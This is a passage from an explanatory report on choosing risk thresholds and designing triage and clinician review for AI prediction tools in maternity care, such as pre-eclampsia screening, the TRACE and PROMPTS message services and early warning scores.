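At its 5% threshold, the invented tool flags 1,195 of 10,000 women. If each flagged woman needs a 30-minute conversation with a midwife, the conversations would take about 600 hours, or roughly a third of one full-time post. At a 1% threshold, with the operating point adjusted, the tool would flag 3,600 women, and the conversations would take about 1,800 hours.

Suppose the clinic can find only 400 hours, enough for 800 conversations. It could raise the threshold to about 8.5%, at which the tool would flag 800 women under the same bell-curve assumption. The tool would then miss about 26 more cases, and the clinic would be acting as if a missed case were only 11 times as bad as a false alarm, although its own staff said 19. Capacity is a legitimate reason to raise a threshold, since time spent on false alarms is taken from other women. But the hospital should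 record this reason and how many more cases it expects to miss. Otherwise people will mistake the higher threshold for a clinical judgement, and nobody will revisit it when staffing improves.

The clinic could also keep the 5% threshold by cutting the time per flag from 30 minutes to 20, which would let it handle all 1,195 flags in its 400 hours. A pharmacist could have the aspirin conversation, or the midwife could fit it into an appointment the woman is already attending.

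Before anyone acts on the tool, a hospital can run it on last year's records to count how many women it would flag. This needs no outcome data. *Mapping Preeclampsia Risk Thresholds to Screen-Positive Rates in Routine First-Trimester Screening* (Mureșan, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count for 5,493 pregnancies at a private fetal medicine centre in Romania. The centre used the Fetal Medicine Foundation algorithm without placental growth factor, one of the proteins in the fullest version. With the measurements the centre now takes routinely, a cut-off of 1 in 100 flagged 16.7% of women. To flag 10%, it would have needed a cut-off of 1 in 66. For every 10,000 women screened, the 1 in 100 cut-off would lead to 670 more conversations about aspirin than the 1 in 66 cut-off.

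The same cut-off flagged only 11.0% of women whose risk was calculated from just their history and an ultrasound measurement. These were different women, so the measurements may not explain the whole difference. In October 2023 the audited centre began measuring blood pressure systematically for the algorithm and moved its cut-off from 1 in 150 to 1 in 100, and the share of women flagged fell from 25.0% to 16.1%. The new cut-off caused most of the fall. At a fixed cut-off of 1 in 100, Mureșan and colleagues found that the share was almost the same with the blood pressure measurement (16.2%) and without it (16.0%). A clinic that looked only at the overall fall could wrongly attribute it to the new measurement.

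Tools that update during pregnancy can produce far more flags. Li and colleagues set the threshold for their short-term model, published in *JAMA Network Open*, to reach 90% sensitivity rather than by weighing harms. For predictions over the next two weeks, positive predictive value peaked at 36 weeks, at 4.6% and 5.7% in the two hospitals whose data were not used for training, or about 22 and 18 flags for each case.

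At the hospital with the lower figure, the model would flag about 555 of every 1,000 women at 36 weeks, including 25 of the 28 about to develop pre-eclampsia. Flagging them does more good than harm only if a missed case is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true if flagged women get an extra blood pressure check, but almost certainly not if they have labour induced. A clinic that already sees every woman weekly by 36 weeks might gain very little from flagging more than half of them.

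Predicting over four weeks instead of two raised the positive predictive value at those hospitals to 7.6% and 9.7%, mostly because more women develop the condition in a longer period. The clinic would get fewer false alarms per case, but each warning would be less precise about when the condition might develop. Because the model can run again at every visit, a woman who stays just above the threshold from 32 weeks onwards could generate five or six flags, so a manager has to plan for the number of flags per week.

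### Calibration where the tool will run

The formula for the threshold works only if the tool is well calibrated. To check this, the hospital runs the tool on recent local records with known outcomes, sorts the women by predicted risk, and counts how many in each band developed the condition. The band around the threshold matters most, because an error there changes the care women receive. If the tool gives 1,000 women a risk of about 5% and 50 of them develop the condition, the true rate probably lies between about 4% and 6.5%. With 100 women and five cases, it could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, a range too wide to be of much use in checking calibration.

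Missing outcomes can make the check misleading. The Romanian centre knew the outcome for only 13.5% of its pregnancies, mainly complicated ones. Pre-eclampsia appeared in 5.5% of those records but in 0.9% of the whole cohort. From those records alone, the centre would have concluded that its algorithm badly underestimated risk. Mureșan and colleagues were right not to estimate detection rates from them.

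Treatment also distorts the comparison. If clinicians give aspirin to the women at highest risk, fewer of them become ill, and a correct prediction looks too high. The best check uses records from before the clinic offered treatment based on risk estimates, though these may be too old to reflect current patients.

The same risk threshold can mean quite different things in different countries. *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes* (2026) describes separate models for Sweden, Chile and Singapore, developed from records of more than 700,000 pregnancies. All three predict roughly the same composite of serious problems, including birth before 37 weeks, low birth weight, stillbirth and major bleeding. One or more of these problems affected 10.4% of pregnancies in Sweden, 21.9% in Chile and 16.3% in Singapore.

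| With 30% of non-cases flagged | Sweden | Chile | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50.4% | 55.4% | 44.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 16.3% | 34.5% | 22.3% |

At the same false alarm rate, a flag in Chile was correct about twice as often as a flag in Sweden. Each country had its own model, and the researchers did not apply one country's threshold in another. If a Chilean hospital used the Swedish model, and none of the extra risk in Chile came from factors the model measures, the odds of a bad outcome would be 2.4 times as high as predicted. A woman with a predicted risk of 5% would have a real risk of about 11%. By setting the threshold at 5%, the hospital would therefore be treating a missed case as 8 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 19 times. In practice, the model would account for some of the difference through the women's age, weight and history, so the error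 would be smaller.

Even a model built from local data can need correcting. The Chilean model had a calibration slope of about 1.45, when a perfect slope is 1. Its predictions were about right on average but varied too little between women. With that slope, a woman given a 10% risk would have a true risk of about 7%, and a woman given 40% would have a true risk near 50%. The researchers suggest recalibrating the model before anyone uses it. In their decision curves for Sweden and Chile, the models had a higher net benefit across plausible thresholds than either current practice or flagging everyone. However, they warn that treatment of high-risk women may have made current practice look worse than it was. The models also ranked women by risk only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65.

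The model from Li and colleagues also needs recalibration because they trained it with class weights, which make each rare case count for more during training. This can improve the ranking of women by risk but usually inflates the predicted risks. A hospital that applied a 5% threshold to the raw output could flag many women whose real risk is far lower.

Refitting a model locally can also reduce false alarms. At one of Li and colleagues' outside hospitals, the original model's predictions at 34 weeks had a positive predictive value of 1.6% over the next two weeks. Adjusting the model with local data raised this value to 2.3%, and retraining the model raised it to 3.1%. Retraining therefore reduced the number of flags for each true case from about 62 to 32. The 3.1% figure varied a lot between test runs, so a hospital can expect some improvement from retraining but can't be sure how much.

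### Should thresholds differ by ethnic group?

A single threshold can flag a much larger share of one group than another. Mureșan and colleagues cite a study by Tan and others in which the 1-in-100 threshold flagged 10% of white women and 34% of women of Afro-Caribbean origin. Preterm pre-eclampsia was substantially more common in the second group.

There are decent reasons to set separate thresholds for different groups. If a third of one group is labelled high risk but only a tenth of another, the first group bears more of the anxiety and extra appointments, and staff may come to see that whole group as a problem. A model may also be less sensitive in one group, as Waymark's was for Hispanic women, and a lower threshold for that group would find more of the cases it misses. A missed case may also do more harm to women who tend to reach hospital later or develop more severe disease, which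 would justify a higher R and so a lower threshold.

To act on the first argument and flag 10% of both groups, the hospital would have to raise the threshold for Afro-Caribbean women. An Afro-Caribbean woman with a 2% risk might then go without aspirin while a white woman with a 1% risk received it. If the estimates are correct and aspirin works equally well for both, the hospital would be withholding a useful drug from the woman more likely to need it. Different flag rates are fair when they match differences in risk and being flagged benefits the patient.

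Lower sensitivity in one group can have two causes. If the model underestimates that group's risk, recalibrating it for the group corrects the error. This has the same effect as lowering the cut-off on the raw score, but also makes the risk shown to the woman accurate. If the estimates are already correct and the group has more women just below the threshold, lowering the threshold for that group means offering them treatment at a level of risk at which the hospital decided not to offer it to others, which needs a reason connected to benefit or harm.

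A lower risk threshold can be justified for women who would be harmed more by a missed case, such as those who live two hours from a hospital. But a woman's ethnicity is a poor guide to where she lives, and the hospital can take distance, previous severe disease or difficulty getting an appointment into account directly. Ethnic categories are also crude. They are of little use for a woman whose parents come from two groups, and some of what they predict probably reflects poverty or poor treatment. In the three-country study, household income and ethnicity were both among the most influential inputs in at least some of the models.

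A cut-off chosen from a small sample may also reflect chance. Bhandari and colleagues note that small studies of the Edinburgh scale often report an unusual best cut-off and recommend it for the population they studied. The much larger pooled data showed no evidence that the scale's accuracy differed between subgroups. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* similarly concludes that such differences in another questionnaire often come from chance in small samples. Maternity datasets can also contain few cases per subgroup. Li and colleagues found no substantial fairness concerns when they compared groups by age and race, but one of their hospitals recorded only 34 cases of pre-eclampsia in Asian women over almost five years. If the model caught 90% of those cases, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be anywhere from the high seventies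 to the high nineties.

On balance, a hospital should use one threshold for each action and apply it to a risk estimate that is calibrated in every group. It should publish the flag rate, sensitivity and observed risk for each group, with the number of cases behind each figure. It should set a different threshold for a group only if there is evidence that the action helps or harms women in that group differently. If there is too little data to calibrate the model for a group, the hospital should not use it to reassure women in that group.

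### Writing it down before the test

Researchers often pick a threshold by trying every cut-off on their data and keeping the one with the best accuracy. The most common method maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Bhandari and colleagues looked at 14 recent studies of the Edinburgh scale. In their abstracts, 13 reported results for only one best-performing cut-off, and 11 of the 13 had chosen it by maximising J.

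Choosing a cut-off and measuring its accuracy in the same sample makes the tool look more accurate than it is. Some women in any sample score high or low by chance, and the cut-off that performs best is partly the one that happens to fit those scores. In the next group of women, the chance variation will be different. The effect is worse when there are few cases. In a sample of 100 women with 12 depressed, catching one more case raises sensitivity by 8 percentage points.

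Bhandari and colleagues used answers from 13,255 women, 1,625 of whom had major depression, to test how much the best cut-off varies between samples. A cut-off of 11 maximised Youden's J in the full data. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and chose the best cut-off for each sample.

| Women in each sample | Range of "best" cut-offs | Samples that chose 11 | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
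|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 17 | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 6 to 16 | 35% | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 53% | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 8 to 13 | 71% | 1.4 points |

These samples all came from the same women, so any differences between them were due to chance. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the cut-off of 11 to every sample instead of choosing a new cut-off for each, the average sensitivity and specificity were close to the true values. Half the original studies in the pooled data had 190 participants or fewer, which puts them near the top of the table, where the error is largest.

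A larger sample would reduce this bias but would not fix a second problem with Youden's J. For a well-calibrated model, maximising J sets the threshold at the average risk in the population. In the invented population that is 3%, which implies that a missed case is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio comes from how common pre-eclampsia is, not from anyone's judgement of the harms, so it would be the same whether a flag led to a leaflet or a caesarean.

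So the hospital should set the threshold before use and sign a short record of it. For the hypothetical 12-week tool, the record might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Check the inputs, then discuss low-dose aspirin |
| Harm ratio | R = 19, agreed by midwives, obstetricians and women who recently gave birth, with their reasons |
| Threshold | Predicted risk of 5% or more |
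| Expected work | About 1,195 flags and 600 hours per 10,000 women, with a named manager who has agreed to staff it |
| Lowest acceptable result | Sensitivity of at least 65%, and an observed risk of 4–6% among women given about 5% |
| Groups to report separately | Ethnic group, first or later pregnancy, and body mass index, with the number of cases in each |
| Missing inputs | No result, counted separately from unflagged women |
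| Model | Version number and date of any recalibration |
| Changes | Who can change the threshold, and what evidence they need |

A hospital that fixes its risk threshold before testing the tool can still change it, since the test may reveal a better one. The hospital can report the results at every threshold, but the main result should be the one at the threshold it named in advance. If it adopts a new threshold because of the test, the accuracy measured at that threshold is provisional until the hospital has checked it on women whose data it did not use to choose the threshold.

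## Turning flags into triage

A risk threshold determines which women a tool flags, but not who responds or how soon. A flag that leads to a conversation about aspirin can wait for the next clinic, but a message about heavy bleeding needs a response within the hour. Triage therefore needs a few urgency levels, each with a response time and a named responder. It also needs defaults for when information is missing, the woman doesn't answer or the service is down. Hospitals had already worked out much of this on paper before they introduced AI.

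### Early warning scores

An early warning score converts routine measurements into points, which are then used to give staff instructions. England's national version is elearning for healthcare's *Maternity Early Warning Score (MEWS)*, a two-page chart that a midwife can complete by hand. Each vital sign scores 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Vital sign | 2 (low) | 1 (low) | 0 | 1 (high) | 2 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
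| Breaths per minute | 6 or less | 7–8 | 9–21 | 22–24 | 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 92 or less | 93–94 | 95 or more | – | – |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.6 or less | 35.7–36.1 | 36.2–37.2 | 37.3–37.4 | 37.5 or more |
| Pulse | 62 or less | 63–70 | 71–112 | 113–121 | 122 or more |
| Pulse from 48 hours after birth | 50 or less | 51–57 | 58–98 | 99–107 | 108 or more |
| Systolic blood pressure | 93 or less | 94–100 | 101–135 | 136–144 | 145 or more |
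| Diastolic blood pressure | 56 or less | 57–61 | 62–88 | 89–96 | 97 or more |

Suppose a woman at 35 weeks takes 20 breaths a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 96%, a temperature of 37.3°C, a pulse of 118 and a blood pressure of 146/92. She scores 1 for temperature, 1 for pulse, 2 for systolic pressure and 1 for diastolic pressure, and the total of 5 determines the response.

| Score | Who reviews her | Medical review | Next observations | Backup |
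|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Usual staff | Not required | At the current frequency | – |
| 2–4 | Midwife in charge and a junior obstetric doctor | Within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Doctor with at least three years of obstetric training |
| 5–7 | Midwife in charge and a doctor with at least three years of obstetric training, who tells the consultant the plan | Within 15 minutes | Within 15 minutes | Consultant |
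| 8 or more | Midwife in charge, senior doctor, consultant and anaesthetic team | Immediately | Continuous | Outreach team |

This woman needs an experienced doctor within 15 minutes. If nobody had taken her blood pressure, she would have scored only 2, and a junior doctor would have had 30 minutes to reach her. This is why the chart requires a score for every vital sign at each entry. Software that counts a blank as 0 would remove that protection.

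If the first doctor can't come, or doesn't come in time, staff must call the backup, who has to arrive within the original time limit, counted from the first call. A midwife who waits the full 15 minutes before calling the backup has already missed that limit, so an electronic version should prompt her well before then.

The chart also allows for concerns outside the score. If the woman, her family or a professional is concerned, or if she has significant bleeding or increasing pain, staff consider treating a score of 0 or 1 as low-medium concern, the level for scores of 2 to 4. If she scores more than 2, they consider moving her up a level. These adjustments matter because a single vital sign adds at most 2 points, so a systolic pressure of 180 scores the same as 146.

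*Development of a national maternity early warning score* (Gerry, Bedford and colleagues, 2024) based the cut-offs on the vital signs of about 1,000 mostly healthy women, so a reading generally scores 2 points if it falls in the highest or lowest 1%. A panel of clinicians then agreed how to respond to the scores. Among these women, 18% of observation sets scored 2 or more, compared with 32% on the Scottish score and 38% on the Irish one. The official chart scores low temperatures more strictly than the tested version, so its rate may be higher.

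Fewer false alarms should help staff take alarms seriously. But too few of the women became seriously ill to estimate how many such cases the score would catch. *Maternal early warning scores shown to be methodologically weak* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that published scores could perform poorly in practice.

Hospitals can also differ in which clinicians they call for the same measurements. On ihub's *Scottish Maternity Early Warning Score (MEWS)* (2018), a colour-coded card, the woman in the example has one red trigger, for her pulse, and two yellow ones, for her blood pressure. For one red trigger, staff should call the charge midwife and a doctor in the second year after qualifying, and repeat the observations in 15 to 30 minutes. Staff using the English chart would call a much more experienced doctor. Cheshire (2021) found similar variation among UK charts and considered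 it likely to weaken both detection and response. Scotland has since decided to adopt the English score and plans to implement it in 2026, according to Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *SPSP MEWS webinar slides April 2026* (2026).

### Triage at the hospital door

Early warning scores mainly serve women who are already in hospital. For women who arrive with a new concern, NHS England's *National maternity triage specification* recommends the Birmingham Symptom-Specific Obstetric Triage System (BSOTS). A midwife sees each woman within 15 minutes of arrival, takes a short history, measures her vital signs, assesses her pain, feels her abdomen and, if she is still pregnant, listens to the baby's heart. The midwife then follows one of eight flowcharts for common reasons for attending, such as bleeding or reduced fetal movement, and assigns a colour:

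- red: further assessment immediately;
- orange: within 15 minutes;
- yellow: within an hour;
- green: within four hours.

*The design and implementation of an obstetric triage system* (Kenyon, Hewison and colleagues, 2017) compared records from before and after one large hospital introduced BSOTS. The share of women assessed by a midwife within 15 minutes rose from 39% to 54%. Thirty midwives applied the flowcharts to written cases and chose the correct colour 91% of the time, but only 68% of the time for yellow cases, mostly because they upgraded a case of reduced fetal movement to orange. Upgrading a case by mistake is safer than downgrading it, but each unnecessary upgrade lengthens the wait for women correctly classed as orange.

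Assigning a woman an urgency colour does not ensure that a doctor is free to see her. After the change, women triaged as orange still waited a median of 76 minutes from arrival to medical assessment, compared with 89 minutes before. This does not prove that staff broke the 15-minute limit, because a midwife can do some of the assessment it refers to. Still, a hospital that plans to act on AI flags should measure the time from the flag to the arrival of someone who can treat the woman. Training may shorten that wait more than software does. A hospital in the review *Implementation, effectiveness, and barriers of obstetric triage in reducing waiting time* trained its staff in triage, and the share of women assessed within 10 minutes rose from 18% to 64%, and later to 85%.

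NHS England wants experienced midwives to answer triage calls, with a low threshold for asking women to come in. It tells services not to diagnose by phone or set a woman's clinical priority before someone has seen her. An English hospital could still use software to decide which message a midwife reads first, but it could not use the absence of a flag to keep a woman at home or to fix her place in the queue when she arrives.

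### One message through TRACE

Families that Noora Health serves in India may live far from a hospital, so its nurses have to judge urgency from WhatsApp messages. Noora's first AI system gave a language model each message and a list of danger signs, and the model decided whether the message described an emergency. To find out why the model had made a mistake, staff had to read its reasoning one message at a time, and any change to its instructions could cause new mistakes elsewhere. TRACE, which replaced that system in June 2026, still uses the model to read messages but uses rules to make the decision.

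Suppose a woman in the antenatal programme, whose profile puts her in the third trimester, writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha". TRACE handles the message in four steps:

1. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google language model, translates it as "the baby is not moving".
2. The model looks for symptoms in a vocabulary written by Noora's clinicians, which maps 745 everyday phrasings to 184 symptoms. It returns "reduced fetal movement", any context in the message and a short explanation.
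3. The rule engine checks the symptom against the rules for antenatal care. Because she is in the third trimester, it labels the message an emergency.
4. A nurse either overrides the flag or refers the woman for immediate care in person.

The clinicians initially wrote 231 rules. Of these, 141 need only one symptom, such as a seizure. The other 90 also need a second symptom or a particular context. For instance, burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever.

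When TRACE makes a mistake, staff can identify the step that caused it. Jagga and colleagues describe a message saying that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted both the severe hypertension and the pregnancy. But the woman was enrolled in a general health programme, and the relevant rule covered only the high-risk pregnancy programme, so TRACE did not flag her. Clinicians can widen such a rule themselves. In another case, someone asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded breathing difficulty in the mother, which caused a false alarm. The vocabulary and rules were correct, so this error was for engineers to fix.

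### What the test showed

Of the 427 real messages in TRACE's test, 147 were emergencies. The counts below follow from the published rates, rounded to whole messages.

| System | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Model given the rules, deciding in one step | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE: model extracts, rules decide | 119 | 28 | 73 |

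When Jagga and colleagues replaced the list of danger signs with the rules and changed nothing else, the system caught 40 more emergencies. Splitting the work into two steps then made little difference to accuracy. The two-step version, TRACE, caught four fewer emergencies than the one-step version and raised 14 fewer false alarms, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the difference is real, the one-step version is better if a missed emergency is considered more than three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Noora pays about 50% more per message for the two-step design, mainly so that it can trace mistakes.

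Noora replaced the old system partly because nurses were receiving too many false alarms. In the test, TRACE raised 29 more false alarms than the old system but also caught 36 more emergencies, which is a good trade-off under almost any weighting of the harms.

TRACE's results varied between programmes. It missed 3 of 32 emergencies among women already known to have high-risk pregnancies, and 13 of 54 in routine antenatal care. About half of its flags in postnatal care were wrong. These groups are small, so the true differences could be larger or smaller.

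The labels treated as correct answers also need some caution. Two of Noora's clinicians independently labelled each of the 769 messages in the full set and agreed on 83% of them. Where they disagreed, the senior clinician's label was final. Both the labels and the rules follow Noora's own protocol, so the test mainly measures how well TRACE reproduces it. The test doesn't show whether the protocol identifies the women who would otherwise come to harm.

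### What the live figures can't settle

TRACE flagged 28,535 of the 152,421 live messages in the published figures. Nurses marked about 5,080 of those flags (17.8%) as wrong. In the test, 38% of flags were wrong.

A lower share of emergencies in live use would not explain this improvement, because it would make a larger share of flags wrong. If TRACE still catches 81% of emergencies and the nurses' verdicts are correct, about 19% of live messages are emergencies and TRACE wrongly flags only 4% of the others, compared with 26% in the test.

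One possible explanation is that live messages are easier to sort. Many may be questions about food or appointments that no rule would match, while the test may have contained more borderline cases. Clinicians have also added 48 rules since launch, which could have changed the results in either direction. Another possible explanation is that nurses agree with flags too readily, a form of automation bias. A nurse in a hurry risks far less by accepting a doubtful flag than by dismissing a real emergency.

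The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make labelling mistakes under time pressure, and they are setting up a check of the overrides. A good check would have clinicians label a random sample of flagged messages without seeing the nurses' decisions.

The evidence on missed emergencies is even weaker, because Noora learns of them only when a nurse reports one. Nurses have not reported more misses than before, but in the test TRACE missed fewer than half as many emergencies as the old system. If that improvement had carried over to live use, reports should have fallen, unless nurses were overlooking many of the misses or not reporting them.

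If TRACE catches 81% of live emergencies, about 5,500 have arrived without a flag, or roughly one in 23 unflagged messages. Nurses answer those messages too, so they probably recognised many of the emergencies, but only when they reached them in the queue. Noora could measure how many emergencies go unflagged by having clinicians label 1,000 random unflagged messages, which would contain about 44 emergencies at that rate. Noora has no long-term evidence yet on what happens to the women, although it plans a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service.

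### PROMPTS in Kenya

Unlike Noora, where nurses answer the unflagged messages, Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service uses software to answer most of them. Women use it by ordinary text message, so they don't need a smartphone. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* that the software assigns each message a topic and a priority. It then either replies automatically, as it did to about 86% of messages at the time of their study, or passes the message to trained staff, who respond to high-priority messages within a minute.

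NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that PROMPTS now receives about 15,000 questions a day. PROMPTS flags about 7% as potentially urgent and sends them to a special queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. That makes about 1,050 urgent messages a day for a team of 18 nurses. Even if every nurse worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, each would have about eight minutes per message. A one-minute response therefore depends on short calls and on messages not arriving in bursts.

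Vatsa and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities, half of which offered PROMPTS. Women at those facilities knew slightly more about danger signs in pregnancy. But the trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for these signs, although a small benefit remains possible. The women reported their own behaviour in 2021 and 2022. The trial tested the whole service, including its reminders and health advice, and did not measure how many urgent messages the software misses.

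Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher interviewed by NPR, asked whether anyone would catch an urgent message that the system treated as routine, and how quickly. This question matters more for PROMPTS than for TRACE, because a woman who receives a reassuring automatic answer may not write again. Jacaranda's nurses audit the quality of answers, but an audit after the reply may be too late for her.

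### A chatbot that sends expert-written replies

In the third design, the software replies to the woman directly, without a nurse, and she has to act on the reply alone. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for women in India. It first looks for clues to how far along the woman is in pregnancy or after birth, such as the week of pregnancy or the newborn's age. It then checks for danger signs, matching fixed patterns to catch clear emergencies and comparing meanings to catch vaguer descriptions. If it finds one, it sends a reply that experts wrote in advance, which tells the woman to get help immediately or the same day. Otherwise, a language model writes an answer from vetted guidelines, and can still tell her to seek care.

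The chatbot's advice for the same symptom can differ by stage. It treats a severe headache with changes in vision as a crisis during pregnancy but as a same-day problem after birth. PROMPTS, in Kenya, tells women after birth to go to the nearest hospital immediately if they have a headache that won't go away or difficulty seeing. This advice is safer, because pre-eclampsia can also begin after birth. An obstetrician should check every entry where the advice differs by stage before a service goes live.

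Jha and colleagues tested the triage on 150 constructed cases. It caught 43 of 45 immediate emergencies and 35 of 45 same-day problems, and raised nine false alarms among the other 60 cases. They counted any escalation as a success, so the results don't show how often a woman who needed help at once would have received same-day advice.

Jha and colleagues also ran the chatbot on 781 real questions. It sent a prepared reply to only 17, and three experts reviewed those replies. Four were emergency replies, all appropriate. The other 13 were refusals to answer, including one to a woman whose vague description of pain might have been a crisis. The experts did not check the routing of the remaining 764 questions, so the four correct emergency replies are very little evidence of how many emergencies the chatbot missed. The prepared replies were also in English, even for women who had written in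 another language. The researchers concluded that the replies needed translating before the chatbot went into use.

### Response times and defaults for a message service

Jagga and colleagues report how quickly TRACE runs, but not how soon a nurse must open a flagged message. A service needs to set that time limit, and another for messages without a flag. The times below are invented examples for a service in which nurses answer every message.

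| Level | Example | First response | Responder | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Baby not moving at 34 weeks | Phone call within 5 minutes | Emergency nurse on shift | Software alerts the shift lead after 3 minutes |
| Same day | Burning urination without fever | Reply within 1 hour | Queue nurse | Software alerts the shift lead after 45 minutes |
| Routine | Question about safe foods | Nurse reads it within 4 hours | Queue nurse | Software alerts the shift lead after 3 hours |

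The service should check these times against its workload. At Noora's volume of 50,000 messages a month, TRACE would raise about 13 flags an hour on average. One emergency nurse would have less than five minutes for each, so the service would need at least two nurses, and more at busy times.

The service could instead send emergency advice automatically, as the Indian chatbot does. This saves a few minutes but sends some women on a long and expensive journey because of a false alarm. If a nurse can call within five minutes, she should speak to the woman first, and the software should send the advice only if she hasn't called by then.

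Missing data should never make a message look routine. If a woman's profile has no due date and her message doesn't say how far along she is, TRACE's rule for reduced fetal movement may not apply, and the message may go unflagged. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their nurses know to ask for missing details, but TRACE doesn't prompt for them. A safer default is to assume the most urgent stage of pregnancy that fits the available information, flag the message and have a nurse ask how far along the woman is. This will cause more false alarms, which the service can count beforehand by running the new default on a month of old messages. Voice notes, photographs and anything else the software can't read should go straight to a nurse.

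The service also needs a plan for **women it cannot reach**, because an unanswered call does not resolve a flag. The nurse can send written advice in the woman's language, call again after 5 and 15 minutes, then try a local health worker or the contact the woman named at enrolment. If the shift changes, the flag should stay open and a named nurse should take it over. About one in ten women in the PROMPTS trial did not have their own phone, so to protect privacy the service should ask at enrolment who else reads the messages and what it can safely send. NHS England wants hospitals to track women who call but don't attend, and women who leave before a review they need. A message service can keep the same counts.

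An outage is easier to plan for if staff have practised working without TRACE, which can't translate messages or extract symptoms when its language model is down. In a four-hour failure at Noora's average volume, about 280 messages would arrive, including about 50 that TRACE would normally flag. Nurses would have to read them all in order of arrival, perhaps using a simple word search in each language to move messages containing "bleeding" or "fits" to the top. An automatic notice should tell women that replies are slow and that they should go to hospital without waiting for a reply if they have a danger sign. If the nurses are unavailable, the notice should give the number of another service that has agreed to take the calls.

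## What the reviewing clinician should do

A triage system gets each flag to a named person within a set time. Manufacturers and hospitals often describe the next step only as "reviewed by a qualified professional", which could mean that a midwife examined the woman or just clicked a button. To ensure that reviewers do more than click a button, the hospital has to set out the review as a written procedure that takes account of the evidence on how reviewers make mistakes.

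### Who can review which flag

The reviewer should be able to do the check that could prove the flag wrong and start the right action if the flag is correct. For a pre-eclampsia flag, a call handler who can't measure blood pressure can't do either. The table applies this rule to common decisions, but local law on what each profession may do takes priority.

| Decision | Reviewer | Whom she calls if unsure |
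|---|---|---|
| Offer aspirin at 12 weeks | Midwife or doctor trained to use the tool | Obstetrician, for example if the woman has a bleeding disorder |
| Respond to a message flagged as an emergency | Nurse or midwife trained in maternity triage | Obstetrician on call |
| Respond to a flag for pre-eclampsia within two weeks | Midwife, who examines the woman | Obstetrician, the same day |
| Start blood pressure drugs, admit the woman or deliver early | Obstetrician | Consultant |
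| Check a flagged woman at home | Community health worker, who takes measurements but cannot close the flag | Supervising midwife or nurse |

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others do. This is a reason not to give the review of flags to the newest member of staff, even though it can look like clerical work.

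The reviewer also needs to know when she must call someone else. An obstetrician writing for Think Global Health describes a woman in rural Cambodia who bled into the tissue around her vagina after giving birth. A colleague tried to stop the bleeding for more than two hours before calling for help. The hospital had never clearly defined when staff had to escalate. The obstetrician argues that a risk flag would have made no difference if nobody with authority was watching for it.

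A midwife should be able to raise the priority of any case without asking permission. She should also be able to override an ordinary flag after examining the woman, and an emergency flag after speaking to her. Many systems require a written reason only for an override, which encourages busy staff to agree with the system. It is better to require one supporting finding whichever way she decides.

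### The order of work

For a flag that isn't an emergency, the review can run as follows:

1. Check that the record belongs to this woman and that the tool's intended use covers her.
2. Compare the tool's inputs with the record, and measure anything missing or out of date.
3. Ask about symptoms, examine her and write down a plan.
4. Open the risk estimate and compare it with the plan.
5. Follow the flag, do more than it recommends, or override it.
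6. Tell the woman, record the decision, and name who acts next and by when.

The estimate stays hidden until step 4 so that the midwife forms her own view first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that summarises research on automation, reports that people over-rely on a machine's recommendation less when they decide before seeing it. The order may matter less for average performance. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. But doctors can do better on average and still follow some bad advice, and hiding the estimate adds little delay when the midwife has to take a blood pressure anyway. In an emergency, the nurse should see the flag immediately.

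The FDA's disclosure list already covers much of what the screen should show. For an individual review, the screen should also show the date of each input. The midwife also needs to know what information the model doesn't use. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) showed a maternal risk model's output to 14 clinicians in Bangladesh, who noticed that it lacked obstetric history and gestational age. A midwife who knows about such a gap can take a previous case of early pre-eclampsia into account herself.

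If two clinicians disagree, staff should take the more cautious, easily reversible step, such as keeping the woman in for another reading, while a named senior decides within a fixed time. The answer may not be obvious to the senior either. In *AI Decision-Making Performance in Maternal–Fetal Medicine* (Friedman, Slouk and colleagues, 2025), 22 specialists rated management plans for 20 invented cases without knowing whether a doctor or a chatbot had written them. Their ratings varied much more for complex cases, partly because they weighed risks to the mother and baby differently.

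The senior clinician should look at the findings before hearing what the tool and the midwife concluded, because bad advice from either can mislead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

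### A flag at 34 weeks with a missing reading

Suppose a clinic uses a tool that reads the health record and estimates a woman's chance of developing pre-eclampsia within two weeks. It flags women whose estimated risk is 1 in 50 or higher. A woman arrives for her 34-week appointment. Her record shows blood pressures of 112/70 at 28 weeks and 124/78 at 31 weeks. Nobody has entered today's reading, so the tool has used the older ones and flagged her.

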